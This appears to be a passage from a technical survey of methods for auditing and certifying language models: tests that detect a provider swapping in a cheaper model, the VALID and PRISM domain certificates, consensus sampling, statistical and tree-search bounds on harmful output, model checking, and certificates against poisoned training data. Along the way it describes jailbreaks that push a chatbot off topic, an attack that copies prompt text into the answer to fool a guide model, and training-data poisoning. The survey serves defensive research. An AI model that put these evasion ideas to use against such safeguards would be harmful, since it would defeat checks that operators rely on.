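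Customers also can no longer set the temperature on many models. Anthropic rejects any value other than the default on Claude 4.7 and later, and advises customers to steer the model through the prompt. According to LiteLLM, a tool that lets programs call many companies' models in one format, GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a temperature setting while reasoning is on. Astra's reasoning is always on, so nobody outside OpenAI can set its temperature to zero.

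OpenAI tried to make answers repeatable. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, and a fingerprint that identifies the current weights and server configuration. The fingerprint was a partial version of the update log that La Malfa and colleagues wanted. OpenAI said that its servers' numerical configuration might change a few times a year, and that answers could occasionally differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched. It has since archived the guide. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* still describes the seed as giving "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, but a customer reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces marks the seed as deprecated and the newer one lacks it.

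These losses affect some kinds of guarantee more than others. The word search of 2020 relies on changes in confidence, so it can't run on a model that withholds probabilities. The vote and the statistical bounds on generated text that appeared in 2025 and 2026 need only independent samples from a distribution that stays the same, but customers can't see whether it does.

### Testing for a swapped model

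Statistical tests can now partly answer that question by checking whether the claimed model could plausibly have produced a sample of the service's answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares an API with a copy of the claimed model that the tester runs locally. For each prompt, the tester generates many local answers, scores them, and finds where the API's answer ranks among them. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test also allows for a dishonest provider that swaps the model for only some requests. Its prompts look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't spot the tester's requests and send them to the real model.

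Honest providers also differ from one another, because they choose their own temperature, add instructions that the customer doesn't see, or penalise repeated words, usually without saying so. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, was designed for this problem. An honest provider's settings shift all its answers in a similar way, whereas a substitute model writes individual answers to which the claimed model assigns very low probability.

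The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. For each answer, the test adds up how far each token's surprise exceeds its expected value, then divides the total by its standard deviation to get a score z. Suppose that at each of 30 positions the claimed model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. A typical answer contains three of the unlikely tokens and has z = 0. An answer with eight of them has z = 3.04, and the claimed model would produce eight or more less than 1% of the time.

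The tester then proceeds in three steps.

1. Choose the single temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up as closely as possible to zero. This absorbs the provider's settings.
2. Count the answers whose score is still above 3.
3. Compare the count with a threshold. To set it, run the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, find for each the count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, and take the largest.

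The developers tried the test on 26 services offering two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They assumed these services were honest based on documentation and a short probe, but a provider that cheated discreetly would also have passed. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. To measure detection, they mixed real answers from cheaper models into answers from the claimed one. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers swapped, the test caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The rank test and another earlier method, both recalibrated to allow for the same range of honest settings, caught no swaps in the short-answer experiments.

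The test is weak against substitutes that closely resemble the original. When the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served by its developer, and the answers were of ordinary length, the test never detected a 10% swap and detected a 25% swap only 7% of the time. So passing the test doesn't establish the limit on ρ that a vote would need, at least when the substitute is a close relative of the claimed model.

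One audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Collecting all 143,955 answers cost $29.92. At that rate, a vote over 1,000 copies of a text would cost about 21 cents for models of this size.

The larger limitation is that the tester needs the weights of the claimed model. Anyone can download the weights of Qwen and Gemma, so the test can be used to check a company that resells open models. Only the makers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude have those models' weights, so customers can't run the test.

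### What deeper access would give an evaluator

La Malfa and colleagues recommend that companies give at least auditors, evaluators and red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults) the source code or a very detailed description, with limits on sharing it. Several of the difficulties they describe would ease if evaluators also had the weights and could search the training data. The evaluators could then check the data for test questions, confirm that an old version still gives its published results, and run a test such as *API-TAIL* on the public service for customers who can't run it themselves.

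The public would still have to trust the evaluator, because nobody else could repeat the checks. Even with the weights, the evaluator could not compute a safe radius or a proven explanation, because verifiers still give useful bounds only for much smaller transformers.

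## 2025: bounding the chance of an off-topic answer

Most certificates for classifiers guarantee that the label stays the same. A chatbot may word the same advice differently each time, so harmless rewording would violate a guarantee that its output never changes. A more useful guarantee limits the probability of unwanted answers, whatever the user types.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, proposed a guarantee of this kind. In their example, a health chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud, but supplies a five-point plan once the user adds a string of odd symbols to the request. Off-topic answers use the operator's computing power and can do harm. In 2023, a supermarket's meal planner made the news for suggesting toxic recipes.

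The paper comes from a different Oxford group from Kwiatkowska's: Cornelius Emde, Alasdair Paren, Preetham Arvind, Maxime Kayser, Tom Rainforth, Thomas Lukasiewicz, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi. They mistakenly left out a ninth author, Bernard Ghanem of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, and the conference refused to add him.

### Certifying one answer, then a whole subject

Emde and colleagues divide all possible texts into three sets. The target domain contains the texts that the operator wants, such as answers to medical questions. The forbidden set, F, contains off-topic texts that an attacker might want or that could cause harm, such as advice on tax fraud. The third set contains harmless off-topic texts, such as "the sky is blue" repeated three times. The operator decides which off-topic texts to forbid. It might forbid even harmless love poems, because users would ask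 for many of them and use up its computing capacity.

Their basic unit is the atomic certificate, which covers a single answer. Let L(y|x) be the probability that a system L responds to the prompt x with exactly the text y. The system has an atomic certificate for y with limit ε_y if

L(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.

The earlier certificates covered a ball around one text or a list of permitted swaps. This one covers every possible prompt, including jailbreaks not yet invented. For an ordinary language model, the only known upper bound on the probability of an output y is the trivial ε_y = 1, since a prompt such as "repeat after me" can make almost any text very likely.

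A domain certificate applies one limit to the whole forbidden set:

L(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every y in F.

The paper informally describes this as an upper bound on the probability that the system gives an answer outside its domain. The formula gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately but not the total probability of giving any of them.

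### Comparing the answer with a small model's probability

Emde and colleagues obtain these certificates with an algorithm called VALID, which adapts a 2023 method by Vyas, Kakade and Barak for keeping models from reproducing copyrighted text. VALID uses two language models. The large model, L, takes the prompt and generates the answers. The guide model, G, is much smaller and is trained only on data from the target domain. G assigns a probability G(y) to each answer y without receiving the prompt, so an attacker can't manipulate it through the prompt.

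A simplified version of VALID works as follows.

1. Sample an answer y from the large model.
2. Return y if L(y|x) is at most c × G(y), where c is a constant that the operator chooses.
3. Otherwise discard y and try again, up to T attempts in total.
4. If no answer passes, abstain.

The test discards answers that are much more probable under the large model than under the guide. A sentence about paracetamol should be fairly probable under both models, but a plan for tax fraud should be probable only under the large model.

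The bound follows from looking at one attempt. If L(y|x) is greater than c × G(y), the answer y always fails the test, so the system returns it with probability zero. If L(y|x) is at most c × G(y), y always passes, so the system returns it with probability L(y|x), which is at most c × G(y). In both cases the probability is at most c × G(y). Over T attempts, the probabilities add up to at most T times that amount. Writing M for the whole system,

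M(y|x) ≤ T × c × G(y).

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so the bound holds for every prompt.

An attacker can get a forbidden answer past the test only by making the large model unlikely to write it. Suppose the guide gives the answer a probability of 10⁻¹², c is 1,000 and T is 5. The cut-off for the large model is then 10⁻⁹. If a jailbreak raises the answer's probability under the large model to 0.2, the answer always fails the test and the system never returns it. If another prompt gives it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, it passes, but the large model almost never writes it. The attacker's best prompt would give it a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹, and even then the system would return it with a probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁹, or once in 200 million requests.

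The drawback is that the system sometimes abstains. If half of the large model's answers to a prompt fail the test, a system with five attempts abstains on that prompt one time in 32.

### Why the threshold depends on length

A constant c works badly because the ratio between the two probabilities grows with the length of the answer. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with a large model that gives every token a probability of 0.1, and a guide that gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it is not.

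| Answer | Ratio L/G per token | Ratio for 3 tokens | Ratio for 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Off topic | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

With c = 1,000, the test would accept the three-token answer that is off topic and reject the ten-token answer that is on topic. VALID therefore allows a certain ratio per token. It accepts an answer of N tokens if

log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ k × N,

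which is the same as replacing c by 2^(kN). The certificate becomes

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

With k = 2, the test permits a ratio of 64 for three tokens and about a million for ten, so it classifies all four cases in the table correctly. For the ten-token off-topic answer, G(y) is 10⁻²⁰, and the bound with one attempt is about 10⁻¹⁴.

The factor 2^(kN) grows with length while G(y) shrinks, so the bound tightens for longer answers only if the guide's average probability per token is below 2^(−k). In the medical experiment described below, k = 5.35 best separated the two kinds of answer. This k allows a ratio of about 41 per token, so the guide's average must be below about 2.4% for the bound to tighten with length.

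### Three domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects. They trained each guide from scratch, using the GPT-2 design.

| Domain | Large model | Guide's parameters | Off-topic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B, adapted to the plays | 33.7 million | Film reviews, sentence pairs from an inference test, an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B, adapted to the news | 109.3 million | Newsgroup posts on other subjects, and the texts above |
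| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | General-knowledge questions and answers, without the medical ones |

For most measurements they scored existing texts from these collections. They set k so that the system rejected 10% of the on-topic answers. In each of the three domains, 95% of the off-topic texts had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰.

They also compared each bound with the probability that the large model gave the same answer after its ordinary, harmless prompt. For the medical chatbot, the bound was lower by a factor of at least two million (10^6.3) for 99% of the off-topic answers, and the median factor was about 10²⁴. This comparison favours the large model, because an attacker's prompt would make the answer more probable.

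The results varied more when Llama wrote the off-topic answers itself. With 10% of on-topic answers rejected, as before, the median bound was 10³³ times lower than the ordinary probability, but for 10% of these off-topic answers it was at least 10⁸ times higher. For those, the certificate adds no information about the model's ordinary behaviour, though it also covers attacks. Getting the bound below the ordinary probability for 90% of the off-topic answers required rejecting about 20% of the on-topic ones.

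A domain certificate depends on the worst answer in the off-topic collection, so it is weaker than most of the atomic certificates. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ and a single attempt, the medical chatbot system rejected 15% of on-topic answers. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the rejections at most settings and raised the bound only fivefold.

Emde and colleagues measured how domain certificates affect usefulness on PubMedQA, a set of 1,000 research questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". They counted a question as correct only if Llama chose the right answer and the system accepted the long written answer that comes with the question. The score was 73.4% for Llama alone, 66.7% with a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵, and 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. The test used the dataset's written answers, so it does not show how often the system would accept answers Llama wrote itself.

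The same check went much worse on the medical and biological questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The system scored 37.1% at ε = 1, a limit that every model meets without any safeguard, and 14.1% at 10⁻¹⁰. The authors attribute this to the guide's training data from PubMedQA, which differs enough from the exam's answers that the guide gives many of those answers low probabilities. The domain that the guide enforces can therefore be narrower than the subject the operator intended, and the operator would have to train the guide on text in every style that users should receive.

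The small model knows only the domain, but using it alone can produce fewer valid answers. On a toy task of sorting characters, a small model trained only on that task produced valid answers 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the larger, general model. A small model that writes poorly can still guide the larger one, because it can distinguish on-topic from off-topic text.

### Many improbable answers can add up

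A domain certificate rules out an attack that makes the model produce one particular text with a probability above the limit, but it doesn't rule out a system that always answers off-topic questions. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability under a model that samples its words. If the model gives each word an average probability of one half, a particular 100-word answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A chatbot could write a plan for tax fraud every time someone asked, in a new wording each time, and each plan's probability would be far below a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

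The evidence that VALID blocks most such plans is its measured rejection rate. At the setting that best separated on-topic from off-topic answers, the system rejected 99% of the off-topic medical examples and 1% of the on-topic ones. Like the accuracy figures in *The King is Naked*, these rates come from testing a sample, and an attacker may find answers that were not in the sample.

The same gap affects the paper's example of how an operator might choose ε. A system that handles 10 requests a second receives about 315 million a year, so Emde and colleagues suggest ε ≈ 10⁻⁹ for an operator who can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. This calculation works for one specific answer, but if the forbidden set contains a million wordings of the same plan, their limits add up to 10⁻³ per request, which would allow about 315,000 such answers a year.

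Rare answers do appear in practice when a model is sampled many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment with 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model gave its most probable answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

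Emde and colleagues point out that adding the atomic limits over all of F would bound the total, but they call this intractable because F is too large and too hard to describe. With the constant threshold, though, there is a shortcut. The limits add up to

T × c × G(F),

where G(F) is the probability that the guide, writing on its own, produces a forbidden text. One can estimate this by sampling from the guide. With T = 5 and c = 1,000, a total below 1% requires G(F) to be below two in a million. About 1.5 million samples without a single forbidden text would establish that with 95% confidence, provided that something reliable checks them.

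The length-dependent threshold made VALID better at recognising the subject, but it also rules out the shortcut, which was the practical way to bound the total. At k = 5.35, the factor 2^(kN) for a 20-token answer is about 10³², and no feasible number of samples could show that G(F) is small enough to offset it. One could instead sample from the finished system, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) does to bound the total probability of harmful output, but such a bound holds only for the given prompt.

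### A sample in place of the forbidden set

Nobody can list every text in F, so Emde and colleagues compute the domain certificate over a finite collection of off-topic texts. This proves the limit for each text in the collection. For all other texts the limit is an estimate, and probably too optimistic, because the maximum over F cannot be lower than the maximum over a sample of it.

Some choices in the experiments also removed difficult texts from the sample. The medical experiment included only answers of at least 10 tokens, because short ones such as "10 million people every year" could belong to either subject. The bound is also weakest for short answers, since the guide gives them higher probabilities. In the news experiment, the most probable texts under both models were strings such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" repeated many times, so the paper reports the 99.99th percentile instead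 of the maximum. Such strings are harmless, and leaving them out of F is reasonable, but they show that the guide can give high probabilities to text far from its subject.

The atomic certificate doesn't have this weakness. An operator can quickly compute the limit for any text from G(y) and the settings. Someone worried about a particular dangerous recipe could check that recipe, though not every rewording of it.

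### On topic is not the same as right

The guide doesn't receive the prompt, so G(y) doesn't reflect whether an answer fits the question. In the paper's example of a tax chatbot, "Once a year" is a good answer to "How often is a tax report due?" and a terrible one to "How often should I shower?", but G(y) is the same for both. The paper suggests training the large model to repeat the subject in its answers, so that the second one would mention showering.

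They also acknowledge that the guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A medical guide would probably give "take this with alcohol" and "don't take this with alcohol" similar probabilities, so both could pass. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska had criticized epsilon-balls for ignoring the same kind of difference. VALID limits what the chatbot talks about, but other methods are needed to check that its on-topic answers are true and safe.

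An attacker could also try to make the large model copy text from the prompt into its answer, so that the guide gives the whole answer a higher probability. The authors' example is a meaningless string followed by a request for bomb-making instructions. They think this attack would be difficult because the attacker sees only whether the system answers, and the guide's training data contained nothing about bombs. The theorem still holds for whatever the attacker obtains, but the limit it gives is loose if a copied string has a high G(y).

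### Access to the right probabilities

VALID needs L(y|x) for every answer it samples, so it can't run on the many commercial services that no longer return token probabilities. An operator who runs an open model can compute them, but they must come from the distribution that produced the answer. If the operator computes them at temperature 1 but the chatbot runs at temperature zero, an answer with a computed probability of 10⁻¹⁰ could pass the test even though the chatbot gives it every time, and the bound would be false.

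The proof still holds for reasoning models, because the reasoning can be treated as part of the prompt and the bound holds for every prompt. But after long reasoning the wording of an answer may be more predictable, which would raise L(y|x), so the test might reject more good answers. Emde and colleagues didn't test reasoning models.

### Guides that start from a pretrained model

In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) retested VALID and tried to improve it. They argue that a guide trained from scratch on one subject learns too little about language to recognise more than surface features. Their method, PRISM, starts from Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model, and trains it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers on other subjects. The off-topic examples teach it to give low scores to text on other subjects, which a pretrained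 model would not do by itself.

They compared four ways of training the guide, and two worked well. PRISM-GA raises the probability of medical answers and lowers the probability of other answers. PRISM-BC turns the guide into a classifier that outputs one score for the whole answer. The table shows the certified PubMedQA scores with one attempt. Llama alone scored 72.5% in their setup.

| Guide | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
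|---|---|---|
| VALID, as Emde and colleagues reported it | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, as Zhang and colleagues measured it | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The two measurements of VALID differ sharply, although Zhang and colleagues used the guide that the Oxford group had released. They don't explain why, but a likely cause is their off-topic collection, which they drew from real and synthetic chatbot conversations as well as general-knowledge questions. The worst text in the collection determines how strict the threshold must be, so a wider collection can only make the same ε harder to reach. Two domain certificates with the same ε would then be comparable only if they used the same off-topic texts.

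On LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with 25 chatbots, which none of the guides had trained on, VALID had to reject more than half of the valid medical answers to reach any meaningful ε. Its score still ranked a random medical answer and a random off-topic answer correctly 97% of the time, but a few badly scored texts were enough to spoil the certificate.

Zhang and colleagues also tested false medical answers. They reversed the correct answers in PubMedQA and had a language model write convincing explanations for the wrong ones. Given a true and a false answer, VALID ranked them correctly 80% of the time, Llama-3.2-1B without further training 84%, and PRISM-BC 92%. A better guide can catch some falsehoods, but PRISM-BC would still misrank about one pair in 12.

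PRISM-BC's certificate has a weaker basis than its scores suggest. The proof for a single answer uses only the acceptance rule, so it works with any positive score in place of G(y). But a language model's probabilities for all texts add up to 1, which makes it possible to bound the total for off-topic answers. A classifier's scores have no such limit, so small scores for an enormous number of off-topic texts could still add up to a large total. PRISM also needs examples of off-topic answers, and like VALID it ignores the prompt.

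### Agreement among several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, also build on the copyright method of 2023, but they bound the total probability of unsafe answers. They assume that at least s of an operator's models are safe, but that the operator doesn't know which ones. The algorithm samples an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average across all the models. After R rejections, the algorithm abstains.

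Suppose s is 2 and three models assign probabilities of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁹ to an answer with a hidden security flaw. The average of the two lowest is 10⁻⁹ and the average of all three is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, so the algorithm accepts the answer about three times in a million. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of unsafe answers and any prompt, the total probability of returning an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The algorithm doesn't need a description of the unsafe set, and the bound has no factor that grows with length.

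The drawback is again abstention. If two of three models are safe and their probabilities overlap by 0.2, the algorithm abstains at most 0.9^R of the time, or 12% for R = 20. For long free text, even harmless models may overlap so little that the algorithm would almost always abstain. The experiment used images, and one of three sources hid a card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none for 30 prompts, and with R = 4 it never abstained, but 30 trials can't exclude a true rate of up to 12%. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor that identifies models that are unsafe for a task and excludes them from the group.

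For a chatbot that must stay on topic, the assumption that some models are safe on a given prompt is the weak point. Kalai and colleagues note that one jailbreak often works on many models. The average risk is then high, and a bound of R times that average gives no protection. VALID avoids this problem because its guide never receives the prompt.

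## 2025 to 2026: statistical bounds on what a language model generates

VALID limits the probability of each forbidden text, whatever the prompt, but it doesn't limit the total probability that a system writes any forbidden text at all. For a single prompt, one can bound that total by sending the prompt many times, counting the harmful answers, and calculating which probabilities fit the count. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 extended this approach to harm too rare to find by sampling, to tampered training data and to prompts that vary.

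### Counting harmful answers

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt harmfully with probability p, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance that n answers are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. If p were 0.1%, 3,000 answers would all be harmless only about 5% of the time. An auditor who sees 3,000 harmless answers can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that p is at most about 0.1%. After n harmless answers, the bound is

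1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million answers without a single harmful one.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, also works for counts above zero. Its upper end is the probability at which a sample would contain that few harmful answers or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the probability at which a sample would contain that many or more only 2.5% of the time. Three harmful answers in 3,000 give an interval from 0.02% to 0.29%. With no harmful answers, the lower end is zero and the upper end is 0.12% instead of 0.1%, because this two-sided version reserves half of the permitted 5% error for the lower end.

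Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% only about triples the number of harmless answers needed, to about 9,200 for a bound of 0.1%. At any given confidence, a bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many answers.

The auditor has to fix the number of samples in advance, because someone who stops as soon as the estimate looks good will understate the risk. The model must also stay the same throughout, which customers of a commercial service can't check. The interval is for the rate of answers that the judge flags, so if the judge misses one harmful answer in five, a bound of 0.1% on flagged answers allows 0.125% of answers to be harmful.

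In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict a lower bound on the number of answers a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. They use survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, because an unsafe answer may not appear in any practical number of samples.

### Searching the tree of possible answers

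An answer with a probability of one in ten million appears on average once in ten million samples, and until it appears, sampling gives a lower bound of zero on its probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes a way to prove that such answers exist without waiting for one to appear in a sample. Mahdi Nazeri and Alessandro Abate of Oxford's Department of Computer Science wrote the paper with Anne-Kathrin Schmuck of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany and Sadegh Soudjani of the same institute and the University of Birmingham.

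A language model writes one token at a time, so its possible answers to a prompt form a tree. Each branch is a possible next token, and an answer's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path. Suppose the first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.08. After "Sure", the model names a forbidden ingredient half of the time. That path has a probability of 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04, so the model answers harmfully at least 4% of the time, whatever the other paths contain.

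Nazeri and colleagues assume that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful however it continues. When the search reaches a harmful partial answer, it can therefore count all the continuations as harmful without visiting them. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful paths it has found gives a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful answer, however the search chose those paths. This bound holds with certainty, whereas the Clopper-Pearson interval may be wrong 5% of the time.

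The tree is far too large to search completely, so the search follows estimates of which branches lead to harm. These estimates are based on the model's internal states, the vectors that each layer computes for the text so far.

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted language model.
2. Average the internal states for each group, layer by layer, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction that points towards harmful text.
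3. Score each partial answer by how closely its internal states align with this direction, multiplied by the answer's probability. A small bonus for short texts keeps the search from dropping a branch too early.
4. Extend the partial answer with the highest score by each of its K most probable next tokens. If an extension is harmful, add its probability to the bound. Otherwise, put it back in the tree.
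5. After half the budget, take the most promising partial answers and complete each with its most probable tokens, until it becomes harmful or reaches 128 tokens.

A misleading direction would waste the search's budget, but the bound would still hold. The experiments don't include a search that ignores the direction, so they don't show how much the internal states contribute.

### What the search found

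The judge can be a word list, a trained classifier or a person. In the experiments where the paper shows the judge, it was a word list. For requests about making an explosive, an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three acids. For requests about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three software tools.

The team tested Microsoft's Phi-4 and two of Meta's Llama models, and gave sampling and tree search the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens. The table gives the results at temperature 1, with the choice at each step limited to the model's 20 most probable tokens.

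| Model | Request | Harmful share of samples | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Ingredients of an explosive, for peaceful use | 0 | 0 to 28.4% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ingredients of the explosive, for a bomb | 0 | 0 to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Software for hacking Wi-Fi | 0 | 0 to 9.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Best ways to rob a bank | 0 | 0 to 11.9% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
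| Llama 3.1 8B | Ingredients of the explosive, for a bomb | 0 | 0 to 6.8% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Methods of robbing a bank | 2.5% | 0.06% to 13.1% | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Software for hacking Wi-Fi | 10% | 2.7% to 23.5% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first five rows, the tree search proved that harmful answers exist where sampling found none. The bound for Llama 3.2 3B on the bomb request means that at least one in about 2.5 million answers is flagged. Establishing this by counting flagged answers would take millions of samples. The search also returns the harmful texts, which developers can use to retrain the model. With Phi-4 it found an odd token, "IAA", which is among the ten most probable choices despite its low probability and leads the model into a harmful answer.

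The sampling intervals are wide mainly because the budget was only 1,000 tokens. Judging by the widths, that was enough for between 11 and 69 complete answers. Each experiment took about an hour on one graphics processor, including all the temperatures and values of K, so a larger sample was feasible. Establishing a bound of one in a million by counting sampled answers would still take 3 million of them, or up to 384 million tokens, per prompt.

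The tree search did badly in the last two rows, where harm was common. Sampling established lower bounds of 0.06% and 2.7% there, many orders of magnitude above the tree search's. The tree search adds up the probabilities of harmful answers one at a time, so its total stays close to zero when the harm is spread over a great many improbable answers.

The bounds also vary a lot with the settings. For Llama 3.2 3B on the bomb request, the bound fell from 4 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 1 to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at temperature 0.2. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same request, allowing 10 tokens at each step instead of 20 lowered it from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻¹⁷. Some of this reflects real changes in the model's behaviour, but a drop of ten orders of magnitude suggests that the search often misses most of the harm.

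A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe, and some of these bounds are too small to matter in practice. At a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, a service that answered the Phi-4 request ten times a second would take about 100,000 years on average to produce its first flagged answer. The word lists also make the figures harder to interpret, because they would flag a refusal that mentions one of the acids, and they did flag an answer that listed the explosive, under its chemical name, as one of its own ingredients.

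*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a similar direction to estimate the probability of a harmful answer instead of bounding it. The method shifts the model's internal states to make harmful answers more likely, samples from this unsafe version, and weights each sample to correct for the shift. If the unsafe version writes a certain harmful answer 1% of the time and the original writes it once in a million, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting harmful answers from the original model. The estimate can be too low if the original model sometimes gives harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely gives.

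### Model checking with temporal logic

The tree can also be used to answer questions about how a text develops. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats a model's writing as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each state is the text so far. The questions are written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express the probability that the text eventually has a property φ, or that it has φ at every step. The tool, LLMCHECKER, writes the chain in the language of PRISM, a model checker that Kwiatkowska developed with Gethin Norman and David Parker (unrelated to the guide-training method of the same name). Another program, Storm, computes the answer.

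To keep the chain small, LLMCHECKER takes the most probable tokens at each step until their probabilities add up to a threshold α, or until it has k of them. All other tokens lead to a single end state. Simple programs score each text for gendered words, sentiment, readability or similarity to a protected phrase.

The tests used short prompts. Given "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and five generated tokens, Mistral-7B generated text that leaned towards male terms with probability 3.65% and towards female terms with probability 0.30%. The chain had about 255,000 states, and building and checking it for the male terms took over 13 hours. Given the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma-7B generated text close to the novel's with probability 33%, and Gemma-2B did so with probability 6%.

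Storm computes these figures exactly, but only for the part of the tree that the chain keeps. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the other 67% goes unchecked. The limit k can reduce the share further. In the test of reading ease, α was 0.6 and the text ran to ten tokens, so the chain's guaranteed coverage was 0.6% of the probability at best. A result of zero is therefore weak evidence that the model would not generate a given kind of text. Gemma-7B scored zero for both male and female terms, but Gross and colleagues note that it produced no useful text after that opening.

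Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, use the total probability of the paths that the chain dropped to compute an upper bound. In the worst case, every dropped path has the property in question, so the true probability lies between the chain's figure and that figure plus the dropped share. In the example with "Sorry" and "Sure", if "Sorry" leads to a complete refusal 99% of the time, the search has classified 0.891 of the probability as harmless and 0.04 as harmful. That leaves 0.069 unclassified, so the probability of harm is between 4% and 10.9%. Their method reduces the unclassified share by reopening the dropped branches that carry the most probability.

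They tried this on a small model that plans how to manufacture a part. Its vocabulary has 53 tokens, and only 7,840 different parts are possible, few enough to find the worst input by checking them all. The researchers checked each of eight versions of the model on every part outside its training and validation sets, which took 37,554 chains. One version got every test part right when it always chose the most probable token, but it still gave more than 9% of its probability to other outputs, which it would sometimes produce if it sampled.

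### Certificates against poisoned training data

The bounds so far take the trained model as given, but an attacker may also have altered its training data. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) prove limits on the damage from such changes. Both work at Imperial College London, and Matthew Wicker co-authored the Oxford group's papers on the safe radius for images and on the fragility of grammar in language models.

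The method resembles randomized smoothing, but the vote is among models instead of over altered texts. It splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every token. Changing one training example affects only one shard, so it can corrupt at most one vote per token.

Suppose 20 models vote on the next token, with 12 votes for A, 5 for B, 2 for C and 1 for a harmful token D. Each corrupted vote can move from A to B, which cuts A's lead over B by two. After three such changes A still leads by 9 to 8, so the output is certified against any three changes. Ghitu and Wicker call this stability. Making D win takes six changes, because A still leads D by 7 to 6 after five votes move from A to D. The output is therefore certified against five changes that aim to produce D, which Ghitu and Wicker call validity.

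Stability is often stricter than necessary, because many rewordings are harmless. Validity concerns only whether a particular bad outcome occurs. The certificate for a sequence of tokens is the number of changes that its least robust position tolerates. Each token depends on the ones before it, so all the models must vote on one token before starting the next. Voting on whole phrases is faster, but it scatters the votes over many slightly different phrases and shrinks the margins.

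The largest test used an assistant that chooses among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a model with about one billion parameters. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant call a different tool. This is close to the maximum that a vote among 500 copies can certify.

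Running all 500 models on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Adapting only the last three layers made this about six times faster but lowered the median to 163 examples. Like a classifier's robustness certificate, this one doesn't show that the choice is right. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, or 54% when only the last three layers were adapted.

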